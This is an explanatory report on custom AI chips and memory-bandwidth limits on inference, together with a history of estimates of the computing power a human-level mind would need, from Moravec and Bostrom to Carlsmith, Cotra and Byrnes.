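# Custom AI chips as a competitive advantage, and whether general intelligence needs new hardware

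## What AI chips do and what it would mean to need new ones

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor well suited to the arithmetic of neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image generators and most other current AI. The most common accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia and a few competitors sell on the open market. Some large technology companies also design custom chips, mainly for their own use, such as Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium. A company with its own design may get computing power more cheaply than its rivals, or get more of it when GPUs are scarce.

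A separate question is whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as skilled people, will need new hardware. Some researchers think it will. They could mean that the world needs more chips, faster chips, or a different type of machine, and evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others. Telling the claims apart requires some knowledge of what the chips do and where they lose time.

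### Matrix multiplication, training and inference

At each step of a neural network, the computer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by stored numbers (the weights, or parameters) and adds up the products. Doing this for many outputs at once is a matrix multiplication. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so one pass through it takes about a million multiplications and a million additions. Each of these is one floating-point operation, or FLOP: a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of them per second. Other operations come in between, but in a transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, most are cheap enough to leave out of a first estimate, as How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* explains. (How To Scale Your Model is an online textbook that engineers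 at Google DeepMind published in 2025.)

Training sets the model's weights. The computer runs text through the network (the forward pass) and compares the prediction of each next token, a word or piece of a word, with the actual token. It then works backwards to find how much each weight contributed to the error (the backward pass), and adjusts the weights slightly. Inference means using the finished model to produce answers. It needs only the forward pass, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token (one multiplication and one addition). The backward pass takes another 4, so training takes about 6.

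Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating a 1,000-token answer with the same model takes 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP. Thirty billion such answers take as much computation as the training run, and a service with 300 million users reaches that total after 100 answers per user.

Training and inference also differ in how much of the work can be done in parallel. Training text and user prompts exist in advance, so the chip can process thousands of their tokens at once. But when the model generates text, each token depends on the one before it, so the chip has to run the whole network again for every token. This difference matters at least as much as the FLOP count when choosing hardware.

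### CPUs, GPUs and custom chips

A central processing unit (CPU), the main processor of an ordinary computer, can run any kind of program. According to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*, its weakness for neural networks is that it must load values from memory and store the result for every calculation, and memory is slow compared with arithmetic. The control circuits that make a CPU flexible also take up space on the chip. *Hurdles on the road to AGI*, a set of slides by the Stanford computer architect Hennessy (2026), reports that control circuits occupy 30% of an Intel CPU core and arithmetic circuits 21%, compared with 2% and 39% in Google's second TPU.

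A GPU has thousands of arithmetic units that work at the same time. This suits matrix multiplication, because most of the products do not depend on one another. Google Cloud estimates that a GPU is about ten times as fast as a CPU on typical training work. GPUs began as chips for drawing images and still run a wide range of graphics and scientific programs.

A custom chip runs a much narrower range of programs well than a general-purpose chip does. The multipliers in Google's TPU form a grid and pass results directly to their neighbours, so the chip doesn't have to send intermediate results to memory. But Google Cloud advises against using TPUs for programs that branch often, need high-precision arithmetic, or use unusual operations in the main training loop.

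Custom AI chips and GPUs differ less technically than their names suggest. GPUs now contain their own matrix units, called "tensor cores", which *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025) includes in its survey of the field. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that most accelerators either started with a multiplier grid like the TPU's or adopted one later. Jouppi and his colleagues work at Google and are not neutral, but the convergence is real. Today a custom chip differs from a GPU mostly in who designs it and whose programs it is designed for. Both are conventional digital chips, meaning clocked silicon processors that hold data in one place and do arithmetic in another.

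### Number precision

Computers store each value in a fixed number of bits, and fewer bits make the values coarser. The usual 32-bit format uses 8 bits for the exponent, which sets the range of sizes it can express, and 23 for the fraction, which sets its precision. Google's 16-bit format, bfloat16, keeps the 8 exponent bits and cuts the fraction to 7. It covers about the same range but has only 128 steps between 1 and 2, compared with more than eight million in the 32-bit format. Google's engineers concluded that neural networks need range more than precision. TPUs multiply in 16 bits and add up the products in 32. A 4-bit number has at most sixteen possible values, but developers have found ways to run neural networks on those too.

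As a rough rule, halving the precision doubles a chip's throughput, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends. Each number also takes half the memory. The peak speed of Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU, exactly doubles from 2,307 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits to 4,614 trillion at 8. Comparing two chips' speeds therefore means little unless both are measured at the same precision, and advertisements tend to quote the speed at the lowest precision available. Epoch AI thinks developers had captured most of the easy gains by 2025, since there is little room below 4 bits.

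### Memory bandwidth and utilisation

A chip reaches its peak rate only if numbers arrive fast enough. The weights sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory packaged beside the processor, and memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that can move between the two. OpenXLA's *Roofline Model Tool*, the documentation of a program that engineers use to diagnose slow code, gives the relation in one line:

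achievable FLOP/s = the smaller of (operations per byte × memory bandwidth) and (peak FLOP/s)

Jouppi and colleagues give Ironwood a memory bandwidth of 7,300 gigabytes per second. Dividing its 2,307 trillion operations per second by that bandwidth gives about 316 operations per byte. Google Cloud's specification page, *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, lists 7,380 gigabytes per second, which gives 313. If a program does fewer operations than this for each byte it fetches, memory bandwidth limits its speed and some of the arithmetic units sit idle.

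Writing text for a single user involves only one operation per byte, because each 16-bit weight occupies 2 bytes and the chip does 2 operations with it. The chip therefore runs at 1/316 of its peak, or 0.3%. The 70-billion-parameter model's weights fill 140 gigabytes, which fits in one Ironwood's memory. Reading them once takes 19 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.06 milliseconds.

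The remedy is batching, in which the chip uses each weight it fetches for many users' requests before fetching the next. With a batch of 32 requests, the chip does 32 operations per byte fetched.

| Requests at once | Time to read the weights | Time for the arithmetic | Tokens per second, all users together | Share of peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 19 ms | 0.06 ms | 52 | 0.3% |
| 32 | 19 ms | 1.9 ms | 1,670 | 10% |
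| 316 | 19 ms | 19 ms | 16,500 | 100% |

Up to 316 simultaneous requests, the chip can serve more users at almost no extra cost and without slowing anyone's answer. Past that point, the chip's arithmetic speed limits total output, so adding users only makes each one wait longer.

This is too optimistic because it counts only the weights. The chip also stores intermediate results for each conversation in a key-value cache, and reads that whole cache for every new token. Each user has a separate cache, so batching users together doesn't reduce the amount of cache read per token. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* uses the example of LLaMA 2-13B, an older open model from Meta with 26 gigabytes of weights. One conversation of 8,192 tokens needs a cache of 6.7 gigabytes, so the caches for four conversations take up more memory than the weights. On eight small TPUs, going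 from one user to sixteen raises the theoretical output from about 200 tokens per second to 790, a factor of four, and fills the memory. With a cache one fifth the size, the same step raises output by a factor of nine. Later LLaMA models were designed with a smaller cache for this reason, which eased a hardware limit without new hardware.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a real workload achieves. Training achieves much higher utilisation than text generation because it uses each weight for thousands of tokens at a time. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* reports that on large matrix multiplications, Nvidia's H100 reaches 80 to 85% of its claimed peak and TPUs get closer to 95%. Whole training runs achieve less because the chips must also exchange results over slow links. An Ironwood can send 600 gigabytes per second to its neighbours, a twelfth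 of what it can read from its own memory. Google often quotes goodput, which is the share of time a run makes progress instead of recovering from failures. Goodput was 93% for Gemini 2.5, but a run with high goodput can still leave much of the chips' arithmetic capacity unused.

Lower precision does not fix the imbalance. With 8-bit weights, an Ironwood does twice as many operations per byte, but its peak arithmetic rate also doubles, so it still needs 316 simultaneous requests to keep busy. More bandwidth for each unit of arithmetic does help, and *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes this as one reason Google split its eighth generation into two chips. The training chip, TPU 8t, has a 4-bit peak of 12.6 quadrillion FLOP/s and 6,528 gigabytes per second of bandwidth. The inference chip, TPU 8i, has a lower peak (10.1 quadrillion FLOP/s), more bandwidth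 (8,601 gigabytes per second) and three times as much memory on the processor itself. By the same calculation, TPU 8t needs about 480 simultaneous requests to keep busy and TPU 8i about 290. In November 2026, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed both as coming soon.

### From design to data centre

Designing a chip is only the start of the supply chain. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all send their designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, according to Epoch AI. (Huawei, which US export controls restrict from using TSMC, has a separate supply chain.) SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the HBM, the most expensive component, and TSMC packages it with the processor. TSMC and the memory makers depend on lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds. The finished accelerators go into data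 centres, where each one draws around 1,000 watts and needs cooling, networking and a grid connection. A company that designs its own chip replaces Nvidia only as the designer, and still competes with Nvidia for supply at the other stages.

### Definitions of general intelligence

There is no agreed test for AGI. This report uses the term to mean AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as skilled people. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, requires the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and scores it from 0 to 100% using the kinds of tests psychologists give people. The models available in 2025 fell short because they knew a great deal but had serious gaps, above all in storing new long-term memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that this definition does not state whether it is enough for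 a system to perform well when prompted, which matters a good deal if the aim is a system that can hold down a job. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese essay on the dispute, OpenAI defines AGI by economic value, the researcher François Chollet by how efficiently a system learns, and Anthropic by whether it speeds up research.

Whether AGI needs new hardware depends partly on how AGI is defined. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition, test or threshold. If they are right, AGI does not need new hardware, because a model running on conventional digital chips has already achieved it. Someone who expects AGI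 to work reliably over long stretches has grounds to disagree. According to Huxiu, the length of task that Astra could handle alone fell from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rose from 50% to 80%.

The definition of AGI can also determine in advance whether it needs new hardware. The human brain runs on about 20 watts. If AGI had to match people using that little power, conventional chips would be ruled out almost automatically. The working definition sets no power limit, so a system that fills a data centre can count.

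### Three meanings of "new hardware"

The mildest claim is that AGI needs more chips of the present kind. On this view, an Ironwood or an Nvidia GPU is good enough, but there are too few of them, and fixing the shortage takes money, factories and power stations. If this is true, the companies that can get the most chips are best placed, and a custom design may help with that.

A stronger claim is that AGI needs better conventional digital chips, with faster memory, quicker links or less energy per operation. TPU 8i is one such improvement. In practice, this claim often amounts to the mild one, because doubling a chip's performance per dollar gives the buyer as much extra computing power as doubling the budget. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has doubled about every two and a half years since the early 2010s. Better chips are a separate requirement only where more chips can't substitute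 for them. Suppose a problem took a single chain of reasoning a billion tokens long. At 52 tokens per second, one Ironwood would need 222 days. A thousand more chips could work on a thousand other problems in that time. They could also speed up this one by splitting the model's weights among them and reading the parts in parallel, but only until communication between chips takes more time than the split saves. After that, only a faster chip or a different model shortens the wait.

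The most radical claim is that AGI needs a different kind of machine. Candidates include chips that compute inside the memory, analogue chips that represent numbers as physical quantities such as currents, and neuromorphic chips, which copy features of nervous systems. Their advocates argue that keeping memory and arithmetic apart wastes energy. In the figures that Hennessy reproduces, a 16-bit multiplication uses 1.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while one access to memory outside the chip uses 1,300 to 2,600. Batching greatly reduces this gap by using each fetched number in many multiplications. If one fetch serves 316 multiplications, the fetch energy per multiplication is roughly four to eight times that of the multiplication itself, instead of over a thousand times. The energy argument also supports only a weak version of the claim, that conventional chips could produce AGI but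 at a price nobody would pay. The strong version, that no number of conventional chips could ever produce it, needs a different argument.

People often combine these claims with one about software. In his slides, Hennessy states that scaling existing models is unlikely to achieve AGI, and calls for new algorithms, models and architectures as well as better chip technology. Perhaps all four are necessary. But if a new algorithm ran well on TPUs, the obstacle would have been the old models rather than the chips.

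The binding constraint is the input that would speed progress most if there were more of it, given the present supply of the others. Which input that is depends on what one is trying to produce. Epoch AI judges that HBM was perhaps the most binding constraint on making AI chips in late 2025. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, names power as a binding constraint in data centres. Both can be right, because the first claim is about building accelerators and the second is about running them.

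A shortage of computing hardware can hold back AGI even when no new type of chip is needed. A laboratory might already know a recipe for AGI that takes 4.2 × 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the training run worked out earlier. If it owns one Ironwood pod, a cluster of 9,216 chips with a 16-bit peak of 21.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and achieves half that peak, training would take twelve and a half years. With fifty identical pods working together without loss, it would take three months.

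If the laboratory had the fifty pods but not the recipe, another fifty would have some value because researchers could try more experiments, but they would still lack an idea. The laboratory would need a different kind of hardware only if it knew what it wanted to compute, found that no affordable number of pods could compute it, and found no change to the program that got around the obstacle, as the smaller cache did for LLaMA.

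## 1976 to 2023: estimates of the computing power a human-level mind needs

A laboratory that knows how to build AGI but has too few chips can work out how long it will have to wait. Nobody knew how to build AGI in the 1970s, so forecasters used the human brain as a benchmark. They estimated how many operations per second a brain performs, then used the rate at which computers were getting cheaper to predict the year a machine would match it. These forecasts assumed that the software would arrive with the hardware or soon after. Critics objected from the start that the missing ingredient was ideas.

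### Moravec and McCarthy

Hans Moravec, a roboticist who was then a student at Stanford, thought AI had disappointed people because its computers were about a million times too slow. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, based this figure on an estimate that the human visual system applies about 10,000 simple operations, such as edge detection, to a million-pixel image every second. His laboratory's mainframe, a PDP-10, would have needed 160 seconds for one of these operations. He compared AI to aviation, where engineers refined their wings only after they had strong engines, and wrote that "with enough power anything will fly". He thought the electronics industry could close the gap in computing speed within a decade.

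Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, disagreed. McCarthy (1976), in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, saw no guarantee that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even on machines a billion times as powerful. He also thought existing computers could reach it if someone programmed them well enough. He pointed out that Moravec's claim was testable. If computers lacked only speed, a slow one should still get the right answer, just later. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about two days, and a newer model could do it in nine hours, so researchers should already have been able to demonstrate brute-force vision.

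This is a good test of whether anyone knows the program, but a worse one of whether faster machines would help someone find it, because a researcher who waits two days for each result can't try many ideas. Moravec had made that point in his essay, and McCarthy granted that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold speed-up.

Neither McCarthy nor Moravec changed his view much. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls McCarthy joking that AI needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. In a later essay, *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec accepted that existing hardware might be enough for reasoning but called the idea "preposterous" for sight and hearing, because the raw data alone would overwhelm the computers of the time.

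### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec's best-known estimate, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), starts from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because its job is fairly well understood. Moravec calculates that the retina detects about a million edges and movements in each image and handles ten images per second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

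The estimate depends mostly on the last step. In the 1980s Moravec scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10^13. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, but nothing in the method shows that a larger neuron does proportionally more computing.

Moravec also checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he had no independent measure of that fraction, so the comparison only weakly supports the estimate.

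In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), an online preview of his book from the same year, Moravec argued that the arrival of intelligent machines is "paced by the growth of computing power". The date that mattered to him was when that power would become cheap. Supercomputers in 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of his target, but he saw no reason to use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of real people were available. He expected $1,000 machines to have enough power in the 2020s. He also noted that a general-purpose computer may use ten or more times the resources of a machine specialised for one task, but the specialised machine has to be replaced when the task changes, as it usually does in research.

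### Counting synapses

Other forecasters based their estimates on the number of synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to one another. In 1999, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations per second each to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In 2005, he gave 10^19 as an upper bound for simulating a particular personality. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) reviews many such estimates, including Kurzweil's 1999 figure.

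In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used both methods. He assumed 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second at each synapse, and 5 bits per signal. These multiply to 2.5 × 10^17, which he reported as 10^17 operations per second. He treated this as roughly an upper bound and Moravec's 10^14 as a lower one. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. If speeds kept doubling every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024.

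Supercomputers reached the estimated computing power on schedule. In a postscript from October 2005, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second and that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer passed the upper estimate in 2020, at about 4 × 10^17.

This counts against the simplest version of the hardware clock, in which human-level AI arrives as soon as one machine is fast enough. It counts less against Moravec, who had predicted that nobody would use such machines for AI. Bostrom had allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get access to one. In 2008 he added that he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%, and that his paper had made the case for an early date without denying that there was a case against it.

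### The hardware overhang

Shulman and Sandberg (2010) set out the reasoning behind these forecasts in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*. The argument is that computing power beyond that of the human brain will become cheap within several decades and that someone will probably write the software within two decades after that, so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. Critics usually dispute the claim about software, and Shulman and Sandberg asked what would follow if the critics were right.

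Sandberg (2010) compares two cases in *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post about their talk. In the first, hardware is the obstacle, so researchers would build a human-level AI as soon as the biggest computer they can afford can run it. They would have little computing power left for a second copy, and further growth would have to wait for more chips.

If software is the obstacle, chips keep improving for years after they are good enough to run a human-level AI, while researchers look for the missing idea. When someone finds it, the existing hardware can run many copies of the AI, or a few very fast. This surplus is called a hardware overhang. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months and the idea comes 15 years after the chips are good enough, a budget that would once have run one AI will run about a thousand. Salamon (2011), of the Singularity Institute, similarly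 inferred that software-limited AI might run far faster than a human from the day it was finished.

Sandberg concluded that people who are optimistic about software should expect an early and fairly gradual transition, while pessimists should expect a late and sudden one. A transition that is both late and gradual is hard to argue for. He considered a sudden transition dangerous because society would have little warning. He mentioned slowing Moore's law, the steady improvement of chips, but doubted that anyone would want to.

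He leaned towards software as the obstacle. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of computer scientists twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. He suspected that AI needed rare insights, and that 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't do what 1,000 people could do in ten.

The argument treats finding the software and buying the hardware as separate jobs. Machine learning blurs them because, as Carlsmith points out, training turns computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to write. A shortage of hardware can therefore delay the software. An overhang still appears, but for a different reason. Even if training an AI takes all the hardware anyone can afford, that hardware can then run many copies of it at once. For example, a cluster that trains the previous section's 70-billion-parameter model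 in three months could afterwards, at the same utilisation, generate nearly four million tokens per second, enough for almost 400,000 conversations at ten tokens per second each.

### What a brain's worth of computing costs

AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, tried to determine whether "human-level hardware" already existed. Grace (2015) took several estimates of the computing power a human-level mind needs and calculated the cost at the time's market price, about 10^-13 dollars to run one FLOP/s for an hour. Three of the estimates come from a 2008 study of brain emulation by Sandberg and Bostrom and differ in how much biological detail the simulation includes.

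| Estimate | FLOP/s | Cost per hour in 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moravec, scaled from the retina | 3 × 10^13 | $3 |
| Kurzweil, functional emulation | 10^16 | $1,000 |
| Emulation of spiking neurons | 10^18 | $100,000 |
| Emulation of the neurons' electrical behaviour | 10^22 | $1 billion |
| Emulation down to the cell's chemistry | 10^25 | $1 trillion |

By Moravec's estimate, computing power equivalent to a human brain already cost less than most people's wages. Grace wrote that if he was right, and if hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution would already have begun. If computing prices fell tenfold every four years, the cost of the computing power in the three emulation estimates would fall to $100 an hour between 2027 and 2055, depending on the estimate.

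AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) forecast when hardware would match the human brain at the price of human labor. It put the brain at between 10^16 and 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, based on how much information moves around inside it. At $100 an hour for three years, a human costs about $2.6 million, so hardware would match a human at 4 to 130 billion FLOP/s per dollar. Cheap hardware in 2017 provided 0.3 to 30 billion. Depending on which values in these ranges are used and how fast prices fall, the date when hardware matches a human could be anywhere from 14 years before the forecast to 41 years after it. AI Impacts settled on a 30% chance that it had already happened, a 45% chance that it would happen between then and 2040, and a 25% chance that it would happen later. It warned that the estimates were shaky and that human-level AI could arrive at a different time from the hardware,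 since better software can make up for worse hardware and vice versa.

### Carlsmith's estimate

The most careful attempt is a report that the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task the brain can do, given the right software. He compared this to planning a brick bridge by studying an old one. The number of bricks in the old bridge is enough, but a better designer might need far fewer.

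Carlsmith considered four methods and relied mostly on the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the brain's signalling. The functional method takes a part of the brain that computers can already imitate and scales up, as Moravec did. The limit method uses Landauer's principle, a law of physics that sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. At 20 watts, the brain can perform at most roughly 10^22 bit erasures per second. The communication method, which Carlsmith discussed only briefly, works from the traffic between neurons, as AI Impacts did.

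Its core is a multiplication:

synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Carlsmith used a firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, far below the 100 that Bostrom assumed, mainly because spikes use energy. He cites one study's calculation that an average of 1.8 spikes per second in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Multiplying the two ranges gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses each second.

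The remaining factor is the computation needed for each spike. In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount equal to the strength of the synapse. This takes one addition, or one FLOP, and Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit precision would be enough. A more detailed model follows the effect as it fades over about 20 milliseconds, which one researcher estimated would take 40 FLOP per spike. Carlsmith used 100 as his high figure to leave room for error. Multiplying the factors gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

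Besides the computation at synapses, an estimate must include the computation that determines when each neuron fires. Simple models of firing take 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons, which is within the range. A classic model that follows the flow of ions through the cell membrane takes about a million FLOP/s per neuron, which brings the total to 10^17, the top of the range. Some recent neural-network models of single neurons take between 10 million and 10 billion FLOP/s, which would bring the total to between 10^18 and 10^21 if every neuron needed that much. Carlsmith gave these models less weight because nobody knows how much of the detail matters to what the brain accomplishes.

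The calculation also assumes that a silent synapse needs no computation. A simulation that updated every synapse once per millisecond would need 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, each taking one or more FLOP. Carlsmith assumed that learning fits within the same range, and that other signals, such as those from hormone-like chemicals and non-neuronal cells, add comparatively little.

He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for the task, and less than 10% likely that more than 10^21 is needed. He wanted readers to treat these numbers as tentative, and gave the roundworm *C. elegans* as an example of why. Biologists have had a map of the connections between its 302 neurons since 1986, but nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations. With so few neurons, a lack of computing power can hardly be the reason.

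### The brain estimates against a present chip

In 2020 Carlsmith compared his range with Nvidia's V100, a $10,000 GPU that does about 10^14 FLOP/s. Google's Ironwood chip does 4.6 × 10^15 at 8 bits, so his middle figure of 10^15 is about a fifth of one chip's peak. The top of his range would take 22 Ironwood chips, and 10^21, the level he thought unlikely to be needed, would take about 217,000, or 24 full pods.

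Carlsmith deliberately assumed enough memory and bandwidth, and he warned that his figures therefore don't show which actual computers could match a brain. If each of 10^14 synapses takes one byte, as Moravec assumed, the brain's contents fill 100 terabytes. An Ironwood chip has 192 gigabytes of memory, so storing them takes about 520 chips. Together, those chips can do more than twenty times as many operations per second as the top of Carlsmith's range. They could read their entire memory about 38 times per second. That is more than enough if synapses fire once a second, but far too slow if every synapse needs an update each millisecond.

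On these assumptions, memory determines the size of the machine, but 520 chips is still a small fraction of one pod. Someone who thinks conventional chips can't run a human-level mind has to argue that the brain estimates are wrong by several orders of magnitude, or that the brain does something other than compute.

### From running a mind to training one

All of these figures are for running a human-level mind, and creating one may take vastly more computation. Moravec expected this in 1998, when he imagined factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside a robot, that would do the learning once and copy the results into every robot. Carlsmith gives an example from image recognition, where training a network took a billion times as much computation as using it to classify one picture.

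Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, based her 2020 forecast on the computation needed to train a transformative AI, meaning one that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She used "biological anchors," quantities from biology that might indicate the amount. The smallest is the computation a brain does in a human lifetime. A brain that does 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, does 10^24 FLOP. The largest is all the computation done by our ancestors' nervous systems over the course of evolution, which she put at around 10^41 FLOP.

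Between the two, Cotra placed estimates based on how neural networks learn. For a network that takes about as much computation to run as a brain, the computation needed for training depends on how many examples it must see and how long each one lasts. Suppose a network runs at 10^15 FLOP/s and needs 10^14 examples. If it can learn from one second of experience at a time, training takes 10^29 FLOP. If it has to work for an hour before finding out whether it did well, training takes 3,600 times as much. After weighting all the estimates by plausibility, she projected chip prices, algorithmic progress and spending, and estimated even odds of transformative AI by about 2050.

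At its 16-bit peak, one Ironwood pod would perform the lifetime anchor's computation in 13 hours and the evolution anchor's in 150 trillion years. The lifetime anchor has already proved insufficient, because the example run with 70 billion parameters uses four times as much computation and models of that size are not AGI. Either the brain learns more from each operation than these models do, or it starts life with something that evolution supplied.

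Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay. He argued that a brain and a designed machine use computation in different ways, so the amount one needs can't be inferred from the amount the other needs. Similarly, nobody would infer that AGI would arrive once engineers could supply a computer with as many watts as a brain uses. He considered the amount of computation evolution used to be at best an upper bound, too loose to give a useful date. He expected AGI to come from a method that the forecasters didn't know about, and whose computing needs they therefore couldn't estimate.

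Chess supports him to some extent. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano's remark that superhuman chess needs a brain much smaller than an insect's. By Byrnes's rough count, a network with fewer than 50 million parameters is enough, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. Moravec had used Deep Blue as a yardstick for human thought, but the computing power it needed reflected how people wrote chess programs in 1997.

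Yudkowsky's objection is a bigger problem for Cotra than for Carlsmith. Carlsmith claims only that a certain amount of computing power is enough for a human-level mind, which could be true even if a better design needed less. Cotra needed the biological quantities to help predict when people would build one. Her best defence is that she gave most of the weight to the neural-network anchors, which use measurements of how the computing power needed for training grows with model size. But those measurements describe current methods, and a new method could need far less.

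No one knows how little computing power a human-level mind could need. In an exchange that Byrnes quotes, Yudkowsky supposed that a superintelligence could probably fit one onto a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, and that human engineers might eventually fit one onto a home computer from 1995, after a hundred or a thousand years of work. Byrnes doubted that a 286 could store enough knowledge, since its memory is limited to 16 megabytes.

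### Byrnes's gaming PC

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, gave a 75% probability that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, would be enough to run a human-level AGI at human speed. By "human-level" he meant able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He gave an 85% probability that a gaming PC from 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or better. Both estimates assume that people have known how to build AGI for about three years and have had time to make it efficient, so they don't apply to the first AGI, which might fill a data centre.

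He started from Carlsmith's calculation and took the low end of most factors: 10^14 synapses at most, about 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, and one FLOP per spike. That gives at most 10^14 FLOP/s, close to the RTX 4090's 8.3 × 10^13. He regarded 10^14 as very conservative because a programmer who understood the brain's algorithm wouldn't need to imitate neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers orders of magnitude faster directly than by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator. In December 2025 he added the real example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console with a 3-megahertz processor. A perfectly faithful imitation of it struggled to run on a 3-gigahertz PC, although imperfect imitations had played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

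His memory estimate is bolder. He guessed that about a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge a large language model has, and that its contents would compress to 10^10 bits. The whole cortex would then hold around 10 gigabytes, or a thousandth of a bit per synapse. The RTX 4090 reads 1,000 gigabytes per second, so it could read all of this 100 times per second.

In June 2024 Byrnes published two corrections. He raised his limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised 9,000 or more books almost word for word. He also admitted that he had confused the information a brain uses with the capacity it needs in order to learn, since a learner may have to keep track of a huge number of unlikely hypotheses in case one turns out to be true. He kept his probabilities, saying that they already allowed for such errors.

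The first correction matters more than he suggests. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so a 100-gigabyte mind doesn't fit on the card, and parts of it would have to come from the PC's slower main memory. This weakens the claim about one gaming PC, but it doesn't prevent AGI from running on conventional chips, since a single Ironwood has room for the whole mind.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, 108 people gave a median estimate of 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for human-level AI five years after its first demonstration, more than 3,000 times Byrnes's limit. Byrnes's biggest worry was that researchers would miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and compensate with more computation.

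### Sparse circuits and memory traffic

A commenter under Byrnes's post accepted his count of 10^14 spikes per second but said a GPU could not process that many. GPUs reach their peak speed on dense matrices, which contain few zeros. Each neuron connects to only a small fraction of the others, so a matrix of the brain's connections is mostly zeros, and the GPU multiplies those too. The commenter estimated that this raises the requirement to 10^17 FLOP/s.

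Memory bandwidth is a second limit, the same one that slows text generation for a single user. At about one byte per operation, 10^14 operations per second require 10^14 bytes per second. The RTX 4090 delivers 10^12, so about 100 cards would be needed. The commenter considered Byrnes's small figure for stored knowledge irrelevant, because compact storage usually makes a circuit slower to run. Another commenter counted 68 trillion connections updated a thousand times per second. Only 17 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs would be needed for the arithmetic, but about 850 would be needed to hold the 68 terabytes of weights.

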